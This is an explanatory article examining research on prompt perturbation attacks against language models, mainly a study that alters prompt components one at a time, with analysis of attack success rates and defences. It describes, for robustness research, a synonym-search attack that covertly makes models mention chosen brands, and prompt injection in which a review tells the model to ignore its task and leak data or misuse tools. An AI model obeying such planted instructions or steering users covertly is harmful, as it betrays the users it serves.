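# Clear task instructions and training data aimed at parts of the prompt as defences against prompt perturbation attacks

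## What is a prompt perturbation attack, and what are the parts of a prompt?

A prompt perturbation attack is a change to the text of a prompt that makes a large language model give a wrong answer, or an answer that serves somebody other than the user. A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and the prompt is the text it continues, such as a question, a set of instructions, or a document with a request attached. A change as small as a typo, a synonym or a missing word is sometimes enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results vary across versions of the same request.

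*Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends two defences. Users should state the task clearly, and developers should train models on prompts with particular parts altered.

### Why wording changes the output

Software splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) describes how these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position takes in information from the positions before it, so the vector at the last position depends on the whole prompt. The model converts that vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One of those tokens becomes the next piece of the answer, and the process repeats.

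Nothing in this procedure marks two sentences as equivalent. "Classify the review" and "Categorise the review" go in as different numbers, and the model gives them the same treatment only if training has taught it to. Liu and Chu tested how well that works. They took two prompts with the same meaning, called their internal vectors h₀ and h₁, and used a straight-line approximation to put a ceiling on how far the log probability of the correct next token, log π, can differ between them:

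|Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇ log π(h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The first factor is how much the output changes when the vector moves slightly, and the second is how far apart the two prompts' vectors are. An image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together over most of its layers, whereas the language models moved equivalent prompts further apart. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance grew from near zero to about 70 across the layers, so the ceiling on the difference in output is high. A high ceiling doesn't prove that the difference is large, but measured sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer. Typos moved the vectors furthest apart, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenisation, since a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments. Their largest model had 4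 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so for frontier models this mechanism is plausible but not established.

Sensitivity to wording is different from randomness. Models often pick tokens partly by chance, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose 20 genes from identical data under two similarly worded prompts. Some models gave nearly the same list each time they ran a given prompt, but the lists for the two prompts barely overlapped. Consistent answers to one prompt therefore don't show that a small change in wording would leave the answer unchanged.

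The effect can be large, though it varies between models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, and treats the problem as still current. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models and found less sensitivity in larger models, in models with further training on worked tasks, and when the prompt contained examples.

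### The parts of a prompt

Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, listed six common components of a prompt. Zheng and colleagues folded one of them, style instructions, into output formatting, which leaves five. Here they are in an invented prompt for sorting film reviews:

| Component | Function | Text in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Gives the model a persona | You are an assistant at a film magazine. |
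| Directive | States the task or question | Decide whether the review below is positive or negative. |
| Additional information | Supplies background the task needs | The reviewers are teenagers and often sarcastic. |
| Output formatting | Fixes the form of the answer | Answer with one word in capitals. |
| Examples | Show the task done correctly | "I want my two hours back." NEGATIVE |

The review itself, which is material to work on rather than an instruction, comes after all this. The five-part scheme has no separate category for it. Zheng and colleagues count it as part of the directive, while *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates instructions from material and alters only the instructions.

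Few prompts contain all five parts. A prompt with worked examples is called few-shot, and one without them is called zero-shot. Even the directive can be implicit. Schulhoff and colleagues give the example "Night: Noche" followed by "Morning:", which is an implicit request for a Spanish translation. The scheme matches how practitioners write prompts. Google Cloud's *prompt design strategies* offers a template with slots for persona, instructions, context, output format, examples, constraints and a closing recap.

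These components can overlap, however. If the formatting line above read "Answer POSITIVE or NEGATIVE", it would convey most of the task, and a model could probably do it without the directive. The damage from changing one component therefore depends on how much of its information the other components repeat.

### Five ways to alter it

Zheng and colleagues applied five kinds of alteration, always to one component at a time. Applied to the directive of the film prompt, they look like this:

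| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Inserted characters | Decide whether the rev@iew below is positive or negative. |
| Synonym | Decide whether the review below is favourable or negative. |
| Deleted word | Decide whether the review below is or negative. |
| Rewritten sentence | Did the writer of the following review like the film? |
| Deleted component | (The directive disappears; the other four parts stay.) |

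Their procedure inserts characters at 10% of token positions, and deletes or substitutes 10% of the words in the component. Some of these operations are fairer tests of the model than others. A human reader can still understand "rev@iew", but deleting a word may change the meaning of a sentence, as when the word is "not". The rewritten sentence in the table reads like a yes-or-no question, whereas the original required the answer "positive" or "negative". Deleting a component removes information, so a wrong answer afterwards may only show that the information was necessary.

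An altered prompt may not keep its original meaning. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used automatic attack methods to build a harder version of a standard language test, and asked five people to check each example that survived automatic filtering. They report that around 90% of the automatic examples changed the meaning or misled the human annotators too, but their own breakdown implies a lower figure. The filters had already removed 60 to 80% of the examples for failing to fool other models or altering too many words. Roughly half or more of the examples that people checked then failed, either because the annotators disagreed or because the right answer had changed. The model may therefore have done nothing wrong in many of these attacks.

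### Three situations that share the word "attack"

The simplest case is accidental variation, in which there is no attacker. The user, or the developer who wrote the template, controls all of the text and makes an ordinary slip or phrases the request unusually. The attack "succeeds" if the model gets the task wrong.

In a deliberate search, an attacker tries many versions of a prompt and keeps one that does damage. *LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks through prompts that people often get from third parties, such as chatbot suggestions, prompt-improving services and public prompt libraries. The third party can choose the wording and test candidate prompts in advance, but it can't control the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or the operator's hidden instructions. Lin and colleagues swapped in synonyms, scored each candidate by how likely it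 made the model to mention a chosen brand, party or country, and raised the rate of mentions by as much as 78 percentage points. To succeed, an attack had to make the target come up more often without the user noticing anything odd, and a user study confirmed that users didn't notice. The attack could succeed without causing any errors that an accuracy test would catch.

A user can make a typo by accident, and a program can find the same typo by searching for changes that break the model. Benchmarks don't clearly distinguish the two. Zhu and colleagues call both "adversarial prompts", and they search for harmful alterations in order to imitate ordinary users' mistakes. Typos selected because they broke the model are not typical, so failure rates from a search measure how badly a model can do and probably overstate the failure rate an average careless user will see.

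In prompt injection, the attacker writes instructions into material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and never touches the user's prompt. In the film example, the directive would be unchanged, but the review would contain a line telling the model to ignore the magazine and do something else. The attack succeeds if the model carries out the planted instruction, which might mean leaking data or using a tool without permission. Jailbreaks are a fourth type of attack, in which the user is the attacker, writes the whole prompt, and succeeds if the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse.

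These differences matter for defence. A user can rewrite a directive, but has no say over what a stranger puts on a web page.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Zheng and colleagues define it as

ASR = N_success / N_total × 100%

where N_total is the number of attacked samples and N_success the number on which the attack succeeded. What counts as success depends on the task. In their study a classification attack succeeds if the output no longer contains the correct answer, and a translation attack if the output scores below 20 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. For code, another model judges whether the program is correct.

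The formula doesn't account for the errors a model makes on unaltered prompts. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 clean prompts wrong, a clean error of 40%, and gets 46 wrong after an alteration. The ASR is 46%, which suggests that the attack causes failure nearly half the time, but the failure rate rose by only 6 percentage points.

Real baselines can be this high. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a jailbreak study in which supposedly harmful prompts "succeeded" unaltered on 31 to 52% of attempts, depending on the model. Part of the reason was that many of the prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

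A stricter measure counts failures only among prompts that the model answered correctly when clean. Wang and colleagues use this version, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) repeats it. (The printed formula divides by zero for every item the model already got wrong, so the sum has to run over only the items it got right.) In the invented case, the model answered 60 prompts correctly before the alterations and 54 after. If all 40 prompts it first got wrong stayed wrong, there are 6 new failures, and the strict rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. But alterations sometimes turn a wrong answer into a correct one by luck. If that happened to 10 of the 40, there must be 16 new failures, and the rate is 27%. If it happened to all 40, the rate is 77%. The totals are the same in all three cases, so the strict rate can only be calculated from the results for each prompt. Where a paper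 prints only totals, the best available figure is the rise over clean error or the relative loss of accuracy, which Zhu and colleagues call the performance drop rate. Here that rate is 1 − 54/60, or 10%.

The number of tries also affects ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack that works once in a hundred attempts will work at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. They chose 392 because a published comparison had used the best of 392 responses for one jailbreak method but a single response for its rival, and reported ASRs of 89% and 31% respectively. They also found that papers often define ASR ambiguously, so ASRs from two papers may not be the same quantity.

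### The two defences

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* divides remedies for prompt sensitivity into those that leave the model's weights alone and those that change them. Clear task specification is one that leaves them alone. The user writes a directive that specifies exactly what to do and supplies the context the task needs. This takes a little effort and can be tried with any model, though it may not work.

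Training is of the second kind and uses two standard techniques. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen dataset. For instructions, the dataset pairs prompts with good answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable.

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples and usually keeps the original correct answer. For a film review with the answer NEGATIVE, a developer might add a copy with a typo in the directive and keep the answer NEGATIVE, so that the model learns to ignore the typo. If the alteration changes the meaning, the model learns a wrong answer.

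Component-aware augmentation, the version Zheng and colleagues recommend, chooses alterations according to which part of the prompt they change. A developer who believed that models fail mostly when the directive is altered would alter the directive in more of the training copies and the role or formatting line in fewer.

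## Where does the advice come from, and was it tested?

Zheng and colleagues based their advice on attacks on models, and they did not test it as a defence. In work they presented in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, they altered prompts one component at a time and counted how often five models then failed. They did not train any model on altered prompts or compare clear prompts with vague ones. They inferred both recommendations from which alterations seemed to do the most damage, so the recommendations can't be more reliable than the damage figures.

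### Labelling the components

To alter one component at a time, Zheng and colleagues first had to decide which component each sentence belongs to. They give two examples in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made mistakes when given the whole prompt and asked to label its parts. In one, it labelled the Python code that the user wanted changed as "examples". In the other, it left out two sentences, including the one with the password that the task was about.

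Their replacement, PromptAnatomy, goes sentence by sentence:

1. Software splits the prompt at every full stop and question mark.
2. For each sentence, it collects up to two sentences on either side, because a line such as "Use the following format" is hard to classify alone.
3. A language model reads the sentence in that context and assigns it one or more of the five labels.
4. The software looks for sentences that received no label and repeats the process for them.

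Zheng and colleagues counted a prompt as correctly labelled only if every sentence had the label human annotators chose. With GPT-4o doing the labelling, PromptAnatomy scored 100% on all four of their datasets. Five other models averaged between 88% and 93%.

The human labels are less reliable than those scores suggest. Four annotators worked independently and then settled their disagreements by discussion, so the 100% agreement that Zheng and colleagues report presumably describes the labels after the discussion. Even so, the paper gives one sentence two different labels. The sentence tells the model to calculate the minimum number of changes that would make a password strong. It is part of the directive in the reference answer that shows GPT-4o's mistake, but part of the additional information in the printed sample of the finished dataset. Zheng and colleagues single out these two components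 as the most fragile, and the boundary between them is partly a matter of choice.

The researchers also added any missing components before labelling, so every prompt in the study has all five parts, unlike most real prompts. The role line in the Latin translation prompt, for example, describes the model as an experienced specialist with a deep knowledge of historical and religious contexts. If most of the added lines are like this, the task didn't need them, and altering them was likely to look harmless.

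### The experiment

ComPerturb, the attack method, alters one of a prompt's five components at a time. There are five kinds of alteration, which gives 25 altered versions of each prompt. Unlike attacks that search for a damaging change, ComPerturb makes its small alterations at random, so they are more like careless typing than the work of a determined attacker.

| Dataset | Task | The attack succeeds if |
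|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Decide whether an answer addresses a biomedical question, yes or no | The output lacks the correct answer |
| EMEA | Translate Latin into English | The translation scores below 20 on BLEU |
| Leetcode | Count the changes needed to make a password strong | The output lacks the correct answer |
| CodeGeneration | Write or modify Python code | GPT-4o judges the code incorrect |

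The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Qwen2.5-14B, LLaMA3.3-70B and Gemma3-12B. All date from 2024 or early 2025 and are several generations behind current models.

Each dataset has 1,000 prompts, which would make 100,000 altered prompts in all, but some of the results seem to come from fewer. Before any filtering, all 30 of GPT-4o's failure rates on CodeGeneration are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with 200 prompts. With 1,000 prompts, there should also be rates such as 43.7%. A rate from 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so individual results are noisy and the averages over models and datasets are better evidence.

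### The headline figures and the three guidelines

Zheng and colleagues compared ComPerturb with two earlier methods. One is MTTM, which its developers built to test content moderation software, and the other is Zhu and colleagues' PromptRobust. These are the highest ASRs for each method, averaged over the five models:

| Dataset | MTTM | PromptRobust | ComPerturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 45.4% | 47.5% | 64.2% |
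| EMEA | 69.7% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Leetcode | 53.3% | 55.3% | 74.4% |
| CodeGeneration | 36.5% | 35.8% | 65.8% |

The figures in the ComPerturb column almost exactly match the average rate across all five alterations when ComPerturb targets the directive and a filter then keeps the most unusual fifth of the results. For GPT-4o on PubMedQA, for example, the five filtered directive rates are 60.0, 57.4, 64.0, 65.0 and 78.5, and their mean is 64.98, the figure printed in the column. One of the five alterations is deleting the directive altogether.

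The ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, seems to be the main comparison under other names, so it adds no independent evidence that PromptAnatomy and ComPerturb help. It reports an average ASR of 56.0% with neither, 65.2% with PromptAnatomy, 63.7% with ComPerturb and 71.4% with both. To within half a point, these match averages calculated from the main results for the control group and the directive, each without and with the filter. What the ablation calls ComPerturb is the filter, and the published abstract describes the ablation as a test of prompt dissection and filtering.

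Zheng and colleagues draw three guidelines from their results. First, they recommend "clear task specification by users and component-aware adversarial data augmentation by developers", because their attack works better on complex prompts. Second, they advise prompt engineers to protect "high-impact components", because some components proved more fragile than others. Third, they advise users to "avoid vague rephrasing" and developers to train models to withstand changes of meaning, because such changes did more harm than surface noise.

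The conference version adds suggestions that were not in the August 2025 preprint. Developers could strip out special characters, correct spelling, rewrite suspicious prompts, or have the system ask for clarification. Zheng and colleagues tested none of these either.

### Subtracting the control group

Zheng and colleagues report no clean error to compare their ASRs with. Their closest equivalent to a baseline is a control group, which they describe only as the case where "no semantically meaningful component is perturbed". They don't make clear what they altered instead. They report a control result for every kind of alteration, including deletion, so they must have deleted some text. The ablation treats the control group as the condition without PromptAnatomy, so they may have made these alterations anywhere in the prompt, regardless of component boundaries. If so, some will have changed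 the directive.

The preprint by Zheng and colleagues has a legible chart of the averages over all models and datasets. Without the filter, the ASRs in per cent are:

| Component altered | Inserted characters | Synonyms | Deleted words | Rewritten sentence | Deleted component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 60.4 | 59.7 | 61.3 | 59.9 | 84.7 |
| Additional information | 54.8 | 55.2 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 61.8 |
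| Output formatting | 52.8 | 53.6 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Examples | 52.7 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| Role | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 53.4 |
| Control | 54.2 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 61.4 |
| Directive minus control | 6.2 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 23.3 |

Taken alone, the 60% success rate for attacks on the directive overstates how fragile models are. Compared with the control group, a small alteration to the directive adds 5 to 7 percentage points of failures, and deleting the directive adds 23. For the additional information part of the prompt, the difference is 0.4 to 1.3 points, which is too small to base advice on. The paper opens with an example that shows a larger gap between the directive and the role. In that film-review style prompt, inserted characters succeed 30.1% of the time in the directive and 7.3% in the role. In the main experiments, those rates are 60.4% and 52.2%.

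Alterations to the role, the output formatting and the examples all have lower ASRs than the control group in every column, although Zheng and colleagues write that the control group has the lowest. The role's ASR is 2 to 3 points below the control group's for small alterations and 8 points below for deletion. Scrambling the role line is unlikely to improve a model's answers, so the control alterations probably did some damage too. If so, subtracting the control group's ASR understates the directive's importance a little. With the role line as the baseline, the difference is 7 to 9 points for small alterations.

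Most of the failures probably have nothing to do with the attack. PubMedQA is a yes-or-no task, so random guessing would get about half of a balanced set wrong. The models failed on 39% to 53% of prompts when ComPerturb altered only the role line, and a synonym in a sentence about being a response inspector could hardly have caused that many failures.

Part of the reason may be that some of the study's own prompts were confusing, even though it recommends clear ones. In the Leetcode sample, one of the worked examples gives the password 1337C0d3 and the answer 1, but the right answer is 0 because the password already satisfies all the stated rules. The prompt labels this a "Negative Example", which presumably means an answer to avoid, but doesn't explain the label. The PubMedQA sample has similar examples. On that dataset, deleting the examples lowered the failure rate of LLaMA3.3-70B to 38.0%,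 compared with 54.0% for deletion in the control group, and that of Qwen2.5-14B to 37.2%, compared with 47.0%.

The extra harm from altering the directive is at least consistent across models and datasets. Averaged over the four small alterations, it ranges from 4.8 to 7.7 points over the control group across the five models, and from 3.7 to 7.4 points across the four datasets, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Zheng and colleagues describe LLaMA3.3-70B and Gemma3-12B as particularly vulnerable. The extra harm is largest for Gemma, but it is about average for LLaMA, whose failure rate is already higher in the control group.

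### The directive contains the input

The annotated samples suggest that the directive matters more because Zheng and colleagues count the material to work on as part of it, though they don't discuss this explanation. The PubMedQA directive includes the biomedical question and the answer to be checked. The directive includes the Latin passage in EMEA, the password in Leetcode, and the entire Python file in CodeGeneration.

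Deleting the directive therefore also deletes the input. On EMEA, every model failed at least 99% of the time, and none could have done better because the Latin text to be translated was gone. The 23-point jump partly measures how often models can answer a question they haven't seen.

Even with the password removed, between 5% and 18% of the Leetcode outputs still counted as correct, perhaps because the answers are small whole numbers that can be right by luck. On CodeGeneration, GPT-4o as judge passed about a third of the programs that models wrote without seeing either the request or the file. It's hard to see how those programs could have answered the request. GPT-4o may have been judging whether the code looked sound, and if so, the other CodeGeneration figures are suspect too.

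The small alterations have a milder form of the same problem. A character inserted inside a password can alter the number of changes the password needs, and a model that solves the new password correctly will then appear to have failed because of the attack. Zheng and colleagues don't mention any step that protects the input. A directive that contains a Python file is also much longer than a role line, so altering 10% of it makes many more changes.

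The EMEA results fit this explanation. The synonyms came from WordNet, a database of English words, so the substitutions could hardly have changed the Latin passage. Synonym substitutions did only 2.4 points more harm in the directive than in the control group. Deletions, which could remove words from the Latin passage as easily as from the English instruction, did 10.2 points more. Some of the directive's apparent fragility therefore probably comes from damage to the input.

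A developer who followed this advice by copying ComPerturb's alterations of the directive and keeping the original answers would sometimes train the model on wrong answers. For example, the training data might pair a new password with the old password's answer, or half a Latin sentence with a translation of the whole sentence. To avoid this, the developer would need to separate the instruction from the input before altering the directive.

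### Do changes of meaning do more harm?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that changes of meaning ("semantic") do more harm than changes of surface ("syntactic"). They count synonyms and rewritten sentences as semantic, and inserted characters as syntactic. This grouping is strange because they chose synonyms with similar meanings and rewritten sentences with the same meaning, so the experiment can only compare rewording with typos.

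In the directive, where the effect should be clearest, rewording did slightly less harm than typos. Synonyms had an ASR of 59.7% and rewritten sentences 59.9%, against 60.4% for inserted characters. Averaged over all five components, the figures are 54.7% for synonyms, 55.3% for rewritten sentences and 54.6% for inserted characters. After filtering, the ASR for synonyms is 1.2 points lower than for inserted characters. These differences are too small to support a conclusion about meaning and surface. Liu and Chu's measurements don't support the claim either, since typos moved their models' internal vectors further than paraphrases did.

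Deleting words was the most harmful of the small alterations on average, but only by a tenth of a point over rewritten sentences without the filter. Deletion can remove information, which synonyms mostly preserve. Zheng and colleagues say that deleted words mimic underspecified or incomplete prompts, so deletion is the closest of the small alterations to a test of vagueness. The resemblance is loose, because people who write vague prompts leave out requirements rather than a random tenth of their words. The warning against "vague rephrasing" is sensible, but the rewritten sentences came from a collection of paraphrases, and Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how vague they were.

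### The perplexity filter

The headline figures also depend on a filter that uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the standard definition for a text x of t tokens:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability that the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. If every token in a 20-token prompt has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose a typo turns one token into a fragment with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other probabilities stay the same. The perplexity rises to about 27.

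Zheng and colleagues divide the perplexity of each altered prompt by that of the original, which gives a ratio of about 1.36 in this example. They keep the 20% of altered prompts with the highest ratios. They describe this filter in their abstract as "ensuring linguistic plausibility", but a higher ratio means the alteration made the prompt look less like ordinary text, so a filter for plausibility would keep the prompts with the lowest ratios.

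Other researchers who study attacks do favour low perplexity. According to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), defenders so often block high-perplexity prompts that low perplexity has become a practical requirement for an attack. Alon and Kamfonas mention earlier work that minimised perplexity to make adversarial text fluent. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, note that fluent attacks can match the perplexity of ordinary prompts. A filter like Zheng and colleagues' would tend to discard such attacks.

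They justify their choice by saying that a higher ratio means a greater disturbance of meaning, which is only sometimes true. Changing "review" to "rev@iew" raises perplexity but leaves the meaning intact, while changing "minimum" to "maximum" reverses a task and may read just as naturally. Alon and Kamfonas also found high perplexity in harmless prompts, especially short ones with misspellings, mathematics, program code or unusual symbols.

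Zheng and colleagues also cite Alon and Kamfonas as evidence that perplexity indicates how damaging an attack is, but the experiment can't show that. Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 jailbreak prompts with gibberish endings, and nearly 90% of them had a perplexity above 1,000. But they classified prompts by whether the writer's intent was hostile, regardless of whether the attack worked, so they had no success rates to relate to perplexity. Their detector also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in its test set, which read like normal text.

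The filter raises the directive's average ASR from 65.2% to 71.4%, but it raises the control group's slightly more, from 55.9% to 63.3%. The oddest increase is for the role line in CodeGeneration, from about 42% to 58%. That line tells the model it is a seasoned Python developer, and a stranger-looking version of it probably doesn't cause an extra 16% of programs to fail. More likely, the filter selects for certain tasks, such as those with short prompts, where a damaged role line is a larger share of the text, and the models fail at those tasks more often anyway. Failure rates for the same prompts unaltered would show whether this is right.

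An appendix in the conference version checks the filter and reports that prompts in the top 20% had a higher ASR than both the average and the bottom 20%. The chart covers 200 prompts from CodeGeneration, the dataset where filtering raised the directive's ASR the most, by 12.5 points compared with 2.5 on EMEA. Even if the correlation holds elsewhere, it doesn't show whether the altered prompts caused the failures or the tasks were already difficult.

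### Are complex prompts more vulnerable?

Guideline 1, the one that recommends clear specification and component-aware training, rests on the finding that attacks on components work better when prompts are complex. Zheng and colleagues measure complexity with a weighted sum:

PCM = α·C_lexical + β·C_syntactic + γ·C_semantic + δ·C_structural + ε·C_task

C_lexical is the average rarity of the words, C_syntactic is the average depth of the sentences' grammatical trees, and C_semantic is the average distance in meaning between pairs of sentences. C_task is a difficulty rating from 1 to 5. C_structural is k × log(|p|/k + 1), where k is the number of components and |p| is the length of the prompt.

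Zheng and colleagues describe the weights as adjustable but don't give the values they used. If the weights were equal, a high score might reflect little more than the prompt's length. Every prompt has five components once the missing ones are added, so the structural term depends only on length. With natural logarithms, that term is 15.2 for a prompt of 100 tokens and 22.0 for one of 400, while the distance in meaning can't exceed 2.

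Across the four datasets, ComPerturb's lead over the average of its two rivals rises with the complexity score, from 10.2 points to 29.6, but its attack success rate (ASR) does not. Its highest ASR, 81.0%, is on EMEA, which has the lowest complexity score. In the control group, models also fail most often on EMEA, at 69%. A decent translation of a difficult Latin sentence can score below 20 on BLEU because it uses different words from the reference translation.

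Only part of the lead has anything to do with components. The published results allow it to be split into three: how far the unfiltered control group exceeds the rivals, how much targeting the directive adds to that, and how much the filter adds on top. In percentage points, with rounding:

| Dataset | Complexity score | Lead over rivals | Control minus rivals | Added by targeting the directive | Added by the filter |
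|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMEA | 32.1 | 10.2 | −1.5 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| PubMedQA | 34.9 | 17.8 | 0.5 | 11.9 | 5.3 |
| Leetcode | 41.5 | 20.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| CodeGeneration | 44.5 | 29.6 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 12.5 |

Targeting the directive doesn't contribute more as complexity grows. If anything, it contributes less in the two datasets with the higher scores. The lead grows because of the filter, and because the control group alone beats both rivals by about 8 points on Leetcode and CodeGeneration. The control group's advantage is puzzling because it is supposed to leave the meaningful components alone. The rival methods may have altered less text or been run under different conditions.

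Zheng and colleagues also offer an explanation that conflicts with their own finding. They attribute the high ASRs on EMEA and Leetcode to prompts that rely on dense instructions and multi-step reasoning, and say PubMedQA and CodeGeneration are more robust. Yet CodeGeneration has the highest complexity score of the four. A simpler explanation is that Latin translation and password puzzles were already hard for the models, as the control group shows.

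### What survives

The result for the directive holds, but in a weaker form. Damage to the part of the prompt that holds the instruction and the input causes more failures than damage elsewhere, in every model and dataset. The effect is modest for small alterations, and it is unknown how much of it comes from the instruction itself. That part is still the best one to proofread if there is time to check only one part of a long prompt.

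A result that Zheng and colleagues discuss only briefly also gives some support for telling the model what it needs to know. On Leetcode, the additional information contains the rules for a strong password, while the password itself is in the directive. When ComPerturb deleted the additional information, the models failed on 83% of prompts on average, compared with about 62% when it altered the text slightly. On EMEA, the additional information only compliments the translator's skill and remarks on how wide-ranging the content is. Deleting it led to about as many failures as altering it (67% against 68%). So whether the task depends on a component's content matters more than the component's label.

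This is the closest the study comes to evidence for clear specification, but it offers limited support because it compares a prompt with and without its rules, while the advice is about attacks. A clear directive might withstand a typo better than a vague one because the remaining words make up for the damaged one. It might also do no better, or make the model depend more on exact wording. Testing this would require writing the same task clearly and vaguely, making the same alterations to each version, and comparing the increase in failures.

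The evidence for component-aware training is even weaker. Finding that some parts of the prompt are more fragile than others shows where errors occur, but not that training on those errors removes them or works better than altering the whole prompt evenly.

Zheng and colleagues concede that choosing the components and alterations in advance may miss the variety of open-ended prompts, and that four balanced domains may not represent real use. They also say that their alterations mostly change the text rather than its deeper meaning or reasoning, even though one of their findings is about changes of meaning. They leave for future work both alterations to several components at once and defences against attacks on particular components.

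## Does a clear instruction make a model less sensitive to wording?

A clear instruction often makes a model's accuracy steadier across ordinary rewordings of a task, and worked examples usually help further. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, and it doesn't extend to wordings an attacker has searched for. In an early large experiment, such a search cut accuracy by about a third even when the prompts stated the task plainly.

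### Plain instructions under attack

Zhu and colleagues ran that experiment in 2023 for the PromptRobust benchmark, which an earlier version of their paper calls *PromptBench*. They wrote prompts for eight tasks, including sentiment analysis, translation and mathematics, and took test items from 13 datasets. They then altered the prompts at four levels:

| Level | Alteration | Average loss of accuracy |
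|---|---|---|
| Character | Typos | 17–21% |
| Word | Synonyms, or other words that fit the context | 31–33% |
| Sentence | Irrelevant text at the end, such as a random string | 11–12% |
| Meaning | English translations of prompts composed in six other languages | 22% |

The losses are performance drop rates, so they are relative to accuracy on the unaltered prompts. The ranges cover two attack methods per level.

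In character-level and word-level attacks, a program deletes each word of the prompt in turn to find which ones the model depends on most. It then tries replacements, starting with the most important word, and measures how much damage each does. Five volunteers judged that at least 85% of the altered prompts kept their meaning, but some clearly didn't. For example, one of the printed synonym attacks replaces "answer" with "address" in a prompt to calculate the answer to a mathematics problem.

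Zhu and colleagues compared task-oriented prompts, which describe the task, with role-oriented prompts, which give the model a role such as a sentiment analysis tool. The average loss was 33% for task-oriented prompts and 34% for role-oriented prompts. This comparison is weak evidence about clarity because both kinds of prompt name the task and list the possible answers. Adding three worked examples reduced the loss to 21% for both.

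Examples helped partly because Zhu and colleagues didn't let the attack change them, or essential words such as "positive" and "translation". However badly the attack damaged the instruction, the examples still showed the model what to do. An attacker who could edit the whole prompt would damage the examples too.

All these prompts were fairly clear, so the experiment couldn't show whether a vague prompt would have done worse. Later researchers varied how much the prompt specified, and mostly used ordinary rewordings instead of the search.

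### Minimal prompts and full instructions

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) came closest to comparing clear and vague versions of the same task. The study used ten minimal prompts and ten instruction prompts for each dataset. A minimal prompt for film reviews gives the review followed by "All in all, the film was", and the model continues the sentence. An instruction prompt asks for the sentiment, lists "negative" and "positive" as the options, and ends with "Sentiment:".

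Three of the seven datasets involve classifying text by sentiment (SST2), news topic (AG News) or emotion (ISEAR). The other four contain multiple-choice questions. The ten models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of five small models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The base versions were trained only to continue text, and the instruction-tuned versions were trained further to follow instructions.

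Pecher and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. In the first, they took as the model's answer whichever possible label it gave the highest probability as its next token. In the second, they let the model write up to 50 tokens and searched the text for a label. If they found none, or more than one, they counted the answer as a failure.

With the first scoring method, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions varied by 2–3% across the instruction prompts and by 20–30% across the minimal ones. Average accuracy was only about 3% higher with instructions, so some minimal prompts must have worked about as well as the instruction prompts, while others did much worse. Clear instructions helped here mainly by avoiding the bad wordings, so a user who already has a good minimal prompt might gain little by expanding it.

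Average gains can be larger on other tasks. *DETAIL Matters* (2025) reports that detailed prompts raised accuracy by 47 percentage points on mathematical word problems and 36 on logic puzzles, but by only 2 on decision-making. These figures compare different levels of detail and don't show how much accuracy varied between wordings with the same level of detail.

Clarity alone probably does not explain all of the difference in spread that Pecher and colleagues found. All ten of their multiple-choice instruction prompts ask for a letter and end with "Answer:", but only two of the minimal prompts end that way. Others end with "Everything points to" or with the question itself. The first scoring method depends on the next token, and a letter is a much more natural continuation of "Answer:" than of "Everything points to". The minimal prompts therefore differ in how well they specify the answer,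 whereas the instruction prompts are close paraphrases of one another. A fairer test would vary the wording equally in both groups.

Instructions had a clearer advantage under the second scoring method, since models given minimal prompts often did worse than random guessing. This is unsurprising, because a model can sensibly continue "All in all, the film was" without using either label.

#### Inside the model

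The label probabilities help explain why minimal prompts gave erratic results. With these prompts, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the labels probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, so the first scoring method was choosing between labels that the model would almost never write. Instruction prompts usually gave the labels much higher probabilities.

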